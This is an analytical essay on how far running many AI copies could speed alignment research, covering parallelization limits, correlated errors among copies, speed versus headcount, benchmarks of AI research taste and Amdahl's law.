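A company whose AI systems are good enough for alignment research can run many copies of them, but a thousand copies will not do the research a thousand times as fast. Some will repeat each other's experiments, and others will have to wait for results. Because they are copies, they also tend to make the same mistakes.

### The parallel exponent

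Economists call the loss from duplicated and badly coordinated research the "stepping-on-toes effect". The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual equation for it, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

pace of progress = δ × N^λ × A^(1−β)

N is the number of researchers, λ is the parallel exponent, δ is how productive each researcher is, A is the level of technology they have reached, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If nothing else changes, a workforce 1,000 times as large multiplies the pace by 1,000^λ. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises about 32-fold, so research that takes today's staff a year would take about eleven and a half days. If λ is 1, the same research would take less than nine hours.

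Estimates of λ differ so much that the same thousandfold workforce could be worth almost anything.

| Source | λ | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* | 0.2 | 4 times |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | 32 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | 63 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 16,000 times |

The lowest value is an average of published estimates for research in general. Sequeira and Neves found some signs that journals favor certain results. Studies that measured research effort by the number of workers tended to give higher values, so the average is probably too low for a question about headcount.

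An exponent above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues got 1.4 by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. Those estimates measure labor by the number of people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work also helped. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Forecasters chose the two middle values for their models, and none of the four values comes from alignment research.

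### Why the formula fails for very large workforces

Even a good estimate of λ would be unsafe to use for millions of workers, because the formula sets no upper limit on how much adding workers speeds up research. With λ at 0.5, the formula implies that a trillion times as many researchers would do a year's research in about 32 seconds.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to lower a robot factory's production costs. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and each round depends on the one before. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

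Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, calls such tools "parallelization technology". The term covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results back together. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. In Trammell's model,

effective research input = the smaller of N and P

where N is the research labor available and P is the amount that existing tools can put to use. If P is 10,000 times today's workforce and λ is 0.5, research can go at most 100 times as fast as today. A company with a million times today's workforce would get no more from it than a company with 10,000 times.

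Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. AI could reverse this by increasing N suddenly. P would probably jump too, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. But P would still be finite, and raising it further is itself a research problem.

What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast P grows:

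- If P grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, it never limits progress. The standard result holds, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supports: better AI produces more and better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating.
- If P grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
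- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A company whose safety plan relies on a lead of a few months would have to work mostly with the coordination tools it had at the start, or use part of that lead to build better ones.

Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work and accept that the usual formula may not hold for extremely large workforces. They note that economists have checked it only against growth of a few percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more gradual limit than a fixed ceiling. A growing AI workforce could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, and λ would fall as it moved on to harder ones.

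Nobody has measured P, but Trammell proposes an experiment that could. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. They would then see how much further the larger groups got. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and the researchers could test whether better coordination tools changed that size. Even small groups can duplicate work. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three agents working without assigned tasks each wrote the same missing feature.

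The experiment needs careful design because a larger group uses up the easy improvements sooner, so its progress might slow even if the agents work together perfectly. In the full paper, Trammell also suggests studying the improvements people have already made in the public competition to train NanoGPT quickly. If the improvements work independently of one another, separate teams could have found them at the same time, but people probably had to find them in order if some are useful only in combination with earlier ones.

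### Copies with the same blind spots

Coordination tools can stop two copies from doing the same task, but they can't give the copies different ideas. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with him about it for decades. Copies of today's models are much more alike than the members of a human team, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. He expects this limitation to be temporary because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain and could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

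The cost of likeness is easiest to calculate when many copies judge the same thing and the company averages their answers. Suppose N judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of their answers is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

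With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 judges are worth 10,000 / 1,000.9, or about 10, independent judges. The first ten are worth 5.3 and the first hundred are worth 9.2, so the other 9,900 add less than one. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 would be worth 99 independent judges, and at 0.5 they would be worth two.

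Averaging the copies' answers removes their individual errors but not the errors they share. If a model has learned from its training data to rely on a flawed test for deception, all 10,000 copies will rely on it, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the test works. Using different models helps more than adding copies of one. Five different models with 2,000 copies each would be equivalent to about 50 independent judges if errors were uncorrelated between models.

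The formula applies only to pooled judgments, such as scoring research proposals or voting on whether a model is safe to release. If 10,000 copies each write a different test case, the company gets 10,000 test cases, though the copies may all overlook the same kind of deception. Similarity limits a search for a rare idea in a different way, because a thousand copies that look in the same places are barely more likely to find it than one copy.

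### Duplicating one talented researcher

Commenters on *Rebooting the singularity*, a post about a paper written with Tom Davidson, debated a thought experiment about copying a researcher. A critic had objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because each new person brings different ideas, training and experience. The post's author replied by imagining a machine that can duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a leading company, and asked whether n copies of her would contribute less than n newly hired engineers.

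The author thought copies of Ava would do about as well as hired engineers. The copies would start with the same background, but people can retrain and develop new ideas. Hiring also has diminishing returns. The company recruits from a limited pool of talent, so the average engineer is weaker the more it hires, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first. The author concluded that the effective number of researchers rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

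The critic agreed about the first few copies, but argued that in a large software company staffed entirely by Avas, everyone would share her blind spots and nobody would notice them. Scientific progress, the critic said, usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. The critic also doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good as one copy's.

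The author and the critic are each right about a different kind of work. The author pointed out that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel rather than all trying to improve one answer, and for such work a thousand Avas could be worth nearly a thousand researchers. The critic's example, having ideas for a project, is closer to a pooled judgment, where extra copies soon stop helping. A company of Avas would therefore be very good at carrying out a research program but poor at noticing that it had chosen the wrong one. The retraining the author mentioned would help if the copies developed in different directions, for instance after years on separate projects.

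### Speed instead of numbers

A parallel exponent below 1 makes speed more valuable than numbers. If each copy works s times as fast as a person, and experiments speed up to match, then

pace = s × N^λ

A thousand copies at human speed, a hundred at ten times human speed and ten at a hundred times human speed all supply 1,000 researcher-years a year. With λ at 0.5, they multiply the pace of research by about 32, 100 and 316 respectively. The advantage of faster copies shrinks if they have to wait for experiments that run no faster than before.

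In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate what fast copies would be worth when computing power is fixed. They compare three imaginary companies with different workforces but the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
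| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for one year. Each researcher gets 50 years of thinking time, but only one calendar year passes, so the company can't finish a training run that takes several years.

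Greenblatt and Lifland start with SlowCorp because it is easier to imagine. A company with a small, mediocre staff and only a week to work would surely achieve far less than NormalCorp, whatever computers it had. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less, which would make it at least ten times as productive. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, again adding more and better staff and giving them about 50 times as long to think. If the first step matters a great deal, the second should also bring a large gain. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

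They allow for stronger crowding in the larger company. The first step multiplies the staff by 5 and the second by 50, but these increases have about the same effect if λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as the company grows. Each step then raises the pace about threefold through added staff and 50-fold through speed, or roughly 155 to 160 times in all. The guesses of 10 and 20 are much lower because the supply of computing power stays the same. By the headcount formula, AutomatedCorp does 10 million researcher-years of work in a year, 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp, yet even forecasters who expect rapid automation guess that it would make progress only 20 times as fast.

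The most damaging objection is that SlowCorp would struggle for a reason that doesn't apply in reverse. AI companies have developed their methods for far fewer chips than SlowCorp's 625,000 per employee, and SlowCorp couldn't complete a normal training run in a week. A company that had always worked this way would have automated many more of its experiments and found ways to train models in a day. SlowCorp's failure in today's world therefore exaggerates how much labor matters. The commenter who raised this objection had no idea how a well-adapted SlowCorp would perform.

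Greenblatt and Lifland consider a related objection: AI companies may have roughly the right balance of staff and chips, so losing researchers would hurt them more than gaining researchers would help. Similarly, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water hardly improves the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt the objection because the computing power used in AI research grew more than 10 million-fold in about twelve years without becoming useless. A commenter answered that the scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, whose number did not grow in the same way.

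They reply to such doubts by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. Working at NormalCorp's speed would help these aliens enormously, yet they could argue just as confidently that faster thinking would not help them. There is no reason to assume that the benefits of faster research run out at human speed unless someone can show that they do. This is a good argument against expecting no gain, but it doesn't support a gain of 20 over a gain of 5.

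Another reader worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and thought a tenfold gain more likely. Greenblatt and Lifland had assumed that AI researchers would be varied enough to avoid this. But duplication reduces the benefit of extra workers much more than the benefit of faster ones. Even at a λ of 0.4, about the lowest value one of them had heard of, 50 times as many workers are still as useful as a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's workers are already 50 times as fast. A more serious doubt is whether fast workers can make good use of the time while their experiments run. They can spend longer planning the next experiment, but one commenter suspects that the benefit of extra planning falls off quickly.

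### Research that has to be done in order

The companies in this comparison do capabilities research, and alignment research may depend even more on steps that can't be done in parallel. According to the discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, Yudkowsky has made this claim several times, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to reject it. Nate Soares of MIRI gives the fullest argument for it in *A note about differential technological development*.

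Soares gives an example in which aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year projects that people can do at the same time, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brought it two years closer would be disastrous, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

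Soares thinks studying how an existing AI system behaves is easy to divide, because many people could each make separate observations, but that finding the right concepts for understanding minds is much harder to divide. He compares the search for concepts to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed one person to spend years alone rethinking the subject. He also argues that fields often progress by generations, with researchers building on slightly wrong concepts until younger people, who have learned the techniques but are less attached to the concepts, find a better approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doesn't expect people to fit them into five years, however many join.

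Readers objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide. Engineering often speeds up when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. A better objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. If practical methods are good enough for systems about as capable as people, and those systems then help to align their successors, most of the work might be divisible.

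Soares was writing about human researchers, and AI systems that think faster could shorten the 25-year projects. At 50 times human speed, 25 years of pure thought take six months. Adding more copies would leave the 25 years unchanged, so speed is a much better answer to his argument. But speed shortens only the thinking. If 24 of the years are thought and one is spent waiting for experiments, the project takes about a year and a half at 50 times human speed, and at least a year at any speed.

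Faster thinking also doesn't produce new generations of researchers. A system that has learned the wrong concepts may only explore them faster, and copying it doesn't help because the copies share those concepts. A newly trained model could serve as the younger researcher, but training takes time. Ord calls the time needed for one round of such a loop the "generation time", and shows that a minimum generation time limits how explosive growth can be, however much each round achieves. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. At that length, three rounds would take at least nine months of training, which could exceed a company's lead over its rivals. Updating an existing model would be quicker, but might leave the old concepts in place.

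## Research taste and attempts to measure it in AI systems

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. Many fast copies of an AI system speed up most other parts of research, but experiments still need computing power, so somebody has to decide which ones to run. The value of a large AI workforce therefore depends on how well the AI systems, or the people directing them, make these decisions.

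Until recently, forecasters could only ask researchers to guess how AI taste compared with human taste. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure it. Their results range from AI systems doing no better than chance to doing more than twice as well as an expert, largely because the groups tested different skills and compared the systems with different people.

### The parts of research taste

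Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI model behaves better when it recognizes a safety test. Choosing a problem means deciding whether this question deserves a year of work. If two colleagues each write a plan for studying it and there is money for only one, somebody has to judge the proposals. Predicting results means estimating what an experiment will show before running it, which saves money when the answer is nearly certain. If the first experiment gives a puzzling result, the researcher has to choose the next step, such as repeating the experiment or looking for a bug. And if two months of work produce only noise, a researcher with good taste can tell whether it is time to stop.

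*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Tactical taste is easier to test because the experimenter can set the problem and score the outcome, whereas it may take years to see whether a problem was well chosen. But strategic taste may matter more in alignment, where Wentworth's complaint is that researchers pick the wrong problems, not that they study them badly.

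### Taste as a stock that loses value

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut compares taste to a capital stock, such as a factory's machines. Researchers build it up by observing experiments, whether their own or other people's. They lose it by forgetting, and also because the field moves on to questions where old experience is a poor guide. The usual equation for a capital stock expresses the idea:

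taste next year = (1 − d) × taste this year + s × experiments observed

Here d is the share of taste that loses its value each year, and s is how much a researcher learns from each experiment. If d is 0.2, a researcher who stops following experiments loses about half of their taste in three years. If a researcher observes the same number of experiments every year, their taste settles at s × that number ÷ d. Doubling taste permanently requires observing twice as many experiments each year, learning twice as much from each, or losing taste half as fast. Sourbut thinks hiring more people does little to improve learning, and thinking longer about which experiment to run soon stops helping.

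On this account, an AI system that learns from past papers starts with a large stock, because it has read about far more experiments than any person could. But papers usually leave out failed attempts, which teach researchers what not to try. The stock also stops growing when the training data ends, unless the system keeps getting new results to read. Without new results, every copy of the system would lose its taste at the same rate in a fast-moving field.

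An October 2026 experiment supports the emphasis on observation. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of changes to how AI models train or run, and their effects. They asked AI models to predict the effects of changes they had not seen. Across five research settings, Claude Opus 5's ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking. When the model could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

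Extra reasoning helped much less than records did. In one setting, Opus 5 reached 0.65 at its highest reasoning effort without records and 0.89 at its lowest effort with them. The weakest of 13 models did slightly better with records than the strongest did without them. Records from other settings also helped, but less, as one would expect if taste transfers only partly to new questions. Wang and colleagues report no human scores, so their experiment shows what improves an AI system's predictions but not which human predicts equally well.

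A company can give every copy of an AI system the same records of past experiments at once, whereas a new employee needs years to absorb them. This advantage is smaller where few experiments have been run. Nobody has records of aligning a superintelligence, so taste for that problem would have to come from experiments on weaker systems.

### Ideas that look good on paper

Nobody has directly measured how well AI systems choose research problems. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask them for research ideas. Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as more novel than ideas from human experts in natural language processing. However, ideas that sound original can still fail.

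In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher received one idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written it, and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of the idea.

On a ten-point scale, the overall score of the 24 AI ideas fell from 5.4 before the experiments to 3.4 afterward, while that of the 19 human ideas fell only from 4.6 to 4.0. Reviewers of the finished projects weighed more factors and found weaknesses that earlier reviewers had overlooked. With so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger drop is much less likely to be.

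The final scores of the AI system and the human experts were statistically indistinguishable, but this does not establish that the system had reached expert level. The experts wrote their ideas on the spot for the study and may have held back their best ones. A fairer test of a top researcher would use the project that researcher had chosen to spend a year on.

The study also casts doubt on human judges, because their scores for ideas on paper were mostly weak predictors of the scores after the experiments. The more an AI-generated idea excited reviewers, the worse it tended to score afterward. An AI system that perfectly imitated these reviewers would have the same weakness.

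When a company runs many copies of a model, the variety of their ideas matters as well as the quality. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen and two co-authors (2026) found that strong language models produce a range of reasonable ideas, but that the range is narrower than human researchers' and has a different emphasis.

### Judging safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

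Researchers working alone agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, or about whether importance mattered more than novelty. To get more reliable answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher on an estimated 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

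Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of the pairs, narrowly better than chance. All the other models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing. Some mistakes had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions, where this mattered less, Fable 5 reached 69%.

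Readers objected that the researchers could discuss their answers while the models could not. One of the team agreed that it would be more accurate to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their answers. Those researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. A model that scored 77% would match people like them on proposals about which at least one of them felt sure, which is a much lower standard than matching the best alignment researcher in the world.

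A higher score couldn't establish better taste either. Suppose every pair contains a truly better proposal, and each researcher independently identifies it 87% of the time. Two researchers then agree on

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77%

of the pairs. A model that always chose the better proposal would agree with a researcher 87% of the time. But a model no more skilled than the researchers could get the same score by learning to copy their mistakes. If the researchers all shared a mistake, such as a preference for easy problems, a model that avoided it would lose marks.

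*TastyBench* avoids this problem by using citations instead of opinions. Mahajan and co-authors ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gathered citations, then gave AI models short summaries and asked them to predict which papers would rank higher. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly. Even with each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hinted at the results, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.53 with the citation ranking.

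*TastyBench* concludes that these models did not have superhuman taste. It gives no human score, so the models might still have done as well as people. *TastyBench* also cautions that citations may be a flawed measure. A paper may gather citations quickly because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable, and a researcher with excellent taste might not predict either.

### Predicting which idea will work

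A test of research taste can use experimental results instead of citations. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether language models could predict which method in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without this training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

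For a human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, while the trained system was right for 29, or 64.4%. The best person on each topic would have been right for 27. Choosing those people by their scores on the same pairs overstates their skill, because some were probably lucky.

The system clearly beat the group's vote, but that vote did no better than chance. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, whereas a scientist deciding how to spend six months would normally read the main papers and perhaps run a small trial. The result is therefore better evidence that quick predictions are hard than that the system matched a leading researcher. The system kept some of its skill on unpublished ideas, choosing correctly in 21 of 33 pairs.

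Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended almost three years earlier, and it reached only 54%. They suspect that weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge both held it back. The second explanation fits Sourbut's claim that taste loses value as the field moves on.

General-purpose models have since improved. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five of them 269 ideas for changing the solutions to eight machine learning competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues calculate that picking Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea instead of an average one would give about 70% of the gain from picking the best idea.

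The results don't include a human baseline. Also, half of the ideas came from a request to make the score worse, and a harmful change may be easier to spot than the better of two promising ones. Opus 5.5 typically underestimated large effects, which are the ones a researcher most wants to find.

Choosing between two options is also easier than choosing from an open field. Suppose a company has 64 ideas and finds a winner by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to survive six rounds. If the judge is right 64% of the time in each round, the chance that the best idea wins is

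0.64⁶ ≈ 7%

This is better than the 1.6% chance from picking at random, but the company would usually eliminate its best idea. The calculation somewhat understates the chance, since an outstanding idea should be easier to recognize when its rival is poor. But the tournament also assumes that somebody has already thought of the ideas.

### Choosing the next step

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a test of how well Claude makes the smaller choices that come up after a research project begins. The test used real sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see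 how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 64%. The models faced the same moments, so the rise is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing a next step. But Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researchers made poor choices, and says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison.

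Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If f is the share of moments at which a researcher is about to take a detour, a rough estimate of the model's overall success is

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

If a researcher takes a detour at one moment in ten, the model would make the better suggestion about 24% of the time. Its suggestions would be better more than half the time only if researchers took detours at more than two-thirds of moments. The estimate is crude because many choices are neither especially good nor especially bad. The judge could also see where the researcher's choice had led, but not where the model's suggestion would have led.

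An AI system at this level could still be very useful if it could tell when its own suggestion was better. A researcher could then use it to avoid detours and ignore it otherwise. Anthropic's test doesn't measure how well a system judges its own suggestions.

### Designing experiments and knowing when to stop

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took a more direct approach and let AI models lead research until it produced a result. They work at P-Zero Research, whose early findings had already influenced the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They wrote eight new tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist attempts to misuse it. The model under test could propose experiments and interpret the results, but a separate AI system wrote all the code so that the tested model's programming skill would not affect its score.

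Each model could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same chip time and coding system. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard. The score is

taste multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

for reaching the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

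Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. The two trends can differ because progress on a task slows over time. A slightly better result may take an expert many more hours, so a model that reaches it quickly gets a large multiplier.

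This is the strongest evidence that AI systems can equal or exceed experts at part of research taste. The standard is higher than in most other tests because it uses the best of several specialists, who had studied the topic beforehand and had days to work. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a reliable score for measuring progress. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance. The experts also still had the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would do against experts who lacked it too.

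Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most used or combined known methods, and none of them, nor any of the experts' submissions, contained a fundamentally new component. The tasks may not have required new ideas, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models or the experts would find one when a problem did require it.

The transcripts contain some of the best evidence on knowing when to stop. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also bundled several training runs together and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), poor backtracking also contributed to the failure of AI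 agents that attempted two whole research projects.

More reasoning may improve research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning while it waited for results, the model often wrote down in advance what would make it cancel an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. Sourbut may therefore be right that extra reasoning brings limited returns, but even a modest gain could be worthwhile when compute for experiments is scarce.

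### Turning a taste score into a multiplier on output

The AI Futures Model multiplies a company's rate of experiments by its taste, so it is natural to put a measured taste score into the formula. In that model, each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, and the best of three randomly chosen people is about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. This makes the best expert about 1.4 times as good as the median. On these assumptions, the taste of Opus 5.5 is

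2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2

times that of the median researcher, close to the model's original value of 3.7 for the best researcher in a thousand. The confidence interval for the 2.3 gives a range from 1.6, which many good researchers would exceed, to 6.2, which is beyond the human range in the model.

Even this wide range depends on the assumption that the 24 experts were typical of the staff at a leading AI company. To avoid that assumption, an experimenter would need many researchers from the same company to attempt the same tasks. The results would show how far the best researcher was ahead of the median, and where an AI system ranked among them. Two or three people per task are too few to show either.

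The multiplier would also have to hold for the work it is applied to. TasteVal measures the time saved when a researcher runs one experiment after another on a single chip. A company with 100,000 chips runs many experiments at once, and its researchers have to choose a whole batch before they see any results. Alignment researchers often have no reliable score, so their multiplier may be closer to the one from the tasks without a scoring method.

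When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that untested skills, such as choosing problems, improve as quickly as the ones they measured. *TASTE* gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance there at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer, though it roughly matched the best experts at directing experiments in TasteVal.

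Poor problem choice can cancel out a large gain in efficiency. Suppose an AI system gets 2.3 times as much from its computing power as an expert does, but the problems it chooses are worth only 40% as much. Its research is then worth 2.3 × 0.4 = 0.92 times the expert's. If a human expert chooses the problems instead, the research is worth the full 2.3 times as much, as long as the expert can choose good problems fast enough to keep all copies of the system busy.

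## Uneven automation and the tasks that hold back the rest

An AI system might code a hundred times as fast as a researcher but be much worse at choosing what to study. It would then have a jagged profile, with ability far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Leike expected automated researchers to be like this, and one researcher Forethought interviewed thought it highly unlikely that AI systems would match people in everything except speed. The headcount formula uses a single speed, which a jagged system doesn't have. Such a system's effect on research depends on how much of the work it does well, and on whether more of that work can make up for a shortage of the rest.

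### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to combine fast and slow tasks is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of a 100-day project 100 times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 days remain. The project then takes 20.8 days, so it goes 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup only to 5, because the bottleneck tasks, which AI doesn't speed up, would still take 20 days.

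A system that is 100 times as fast on 80% of the work and no faster on the rest is about 80 times as fast on average. A forecaster who put that average into the headcount formula would overstate the system's effect on the project 17-fold.

The figure of 4.8 also assumes that a person does the slow tasks. If the AI system did them itself and took ten times as long as a person, they would take 200 days, and the project would take twice as long as it did without AI. So the same system can make a researcher almost five times as fast but equal only half a researcher when it works alone.

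### When plenty makes up for shortage

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Research is often more flexible. A team that is short of good ideas but has unlimited coding can test each idea more thoroughly. Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity formula:

pace = (w₁ × x₁^ρ + w₂ × x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Each x is the amount of one kind of work, as a multiple of today's amount, and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average, and a surplus of code fully makes up for a lack of ideas. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest input determines the result. The AI Futures Model uses the same formula to combine coders with computing power.

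Suppose 100 people each do one of 100 equally important tasks. AI takes over 80 of the tasks and gets 100 times as much done on each. If ρ is −2, and the people who did those 80 tasks now have nothing to do, the pace rises to

(0.2 × 1⁻² + 0.8 × 100⁻²)^(−1/2) ≈ 2.2

times today's. If those 80 people instead join the 20 who are still working, each remaining task has five people, and the pace rises to

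(0.2 × 5⁻² + 0.8 × 100⁻²)^(−1/2) ≈ 11

times today's. When people stay where they were, the remaining tasks go no faster than before, and the whole gain comes from having more of everything else. When people move, five times as much of the scarce work gets done, and the surplus of AI work adds to that gain.

Amdahl's law also assumes that a researcher who saves time on coding goes straight on to the next task. It gives less than 11 because it treats surplus code as worthless. If each project needs a fixed amount of code and only five times as many ideas are available, a hundredfold supply of code is no better than a fivefold one.

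The table shows how much the answer depends on ρ in the same example.

| Substitution parameter | People stay where they were | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 27 times | 47 times |
| −1 | 4.8 times | 21 times |
| −2 | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| Fixed amounts of each task (ρ → −∞) | No gain | 5 times |

The figures in the right-hand column are based on two optimistic assumptions, that former coders are as good at choosing problems as the people who already did it and that five people get five times as much done as one. If the parallel exponent is 0.5, five people do only 2.2 times as much as one, and the 11 falls to 5. If the former coders can't do the remaining tasks at all, the 11 falls to 2.2.

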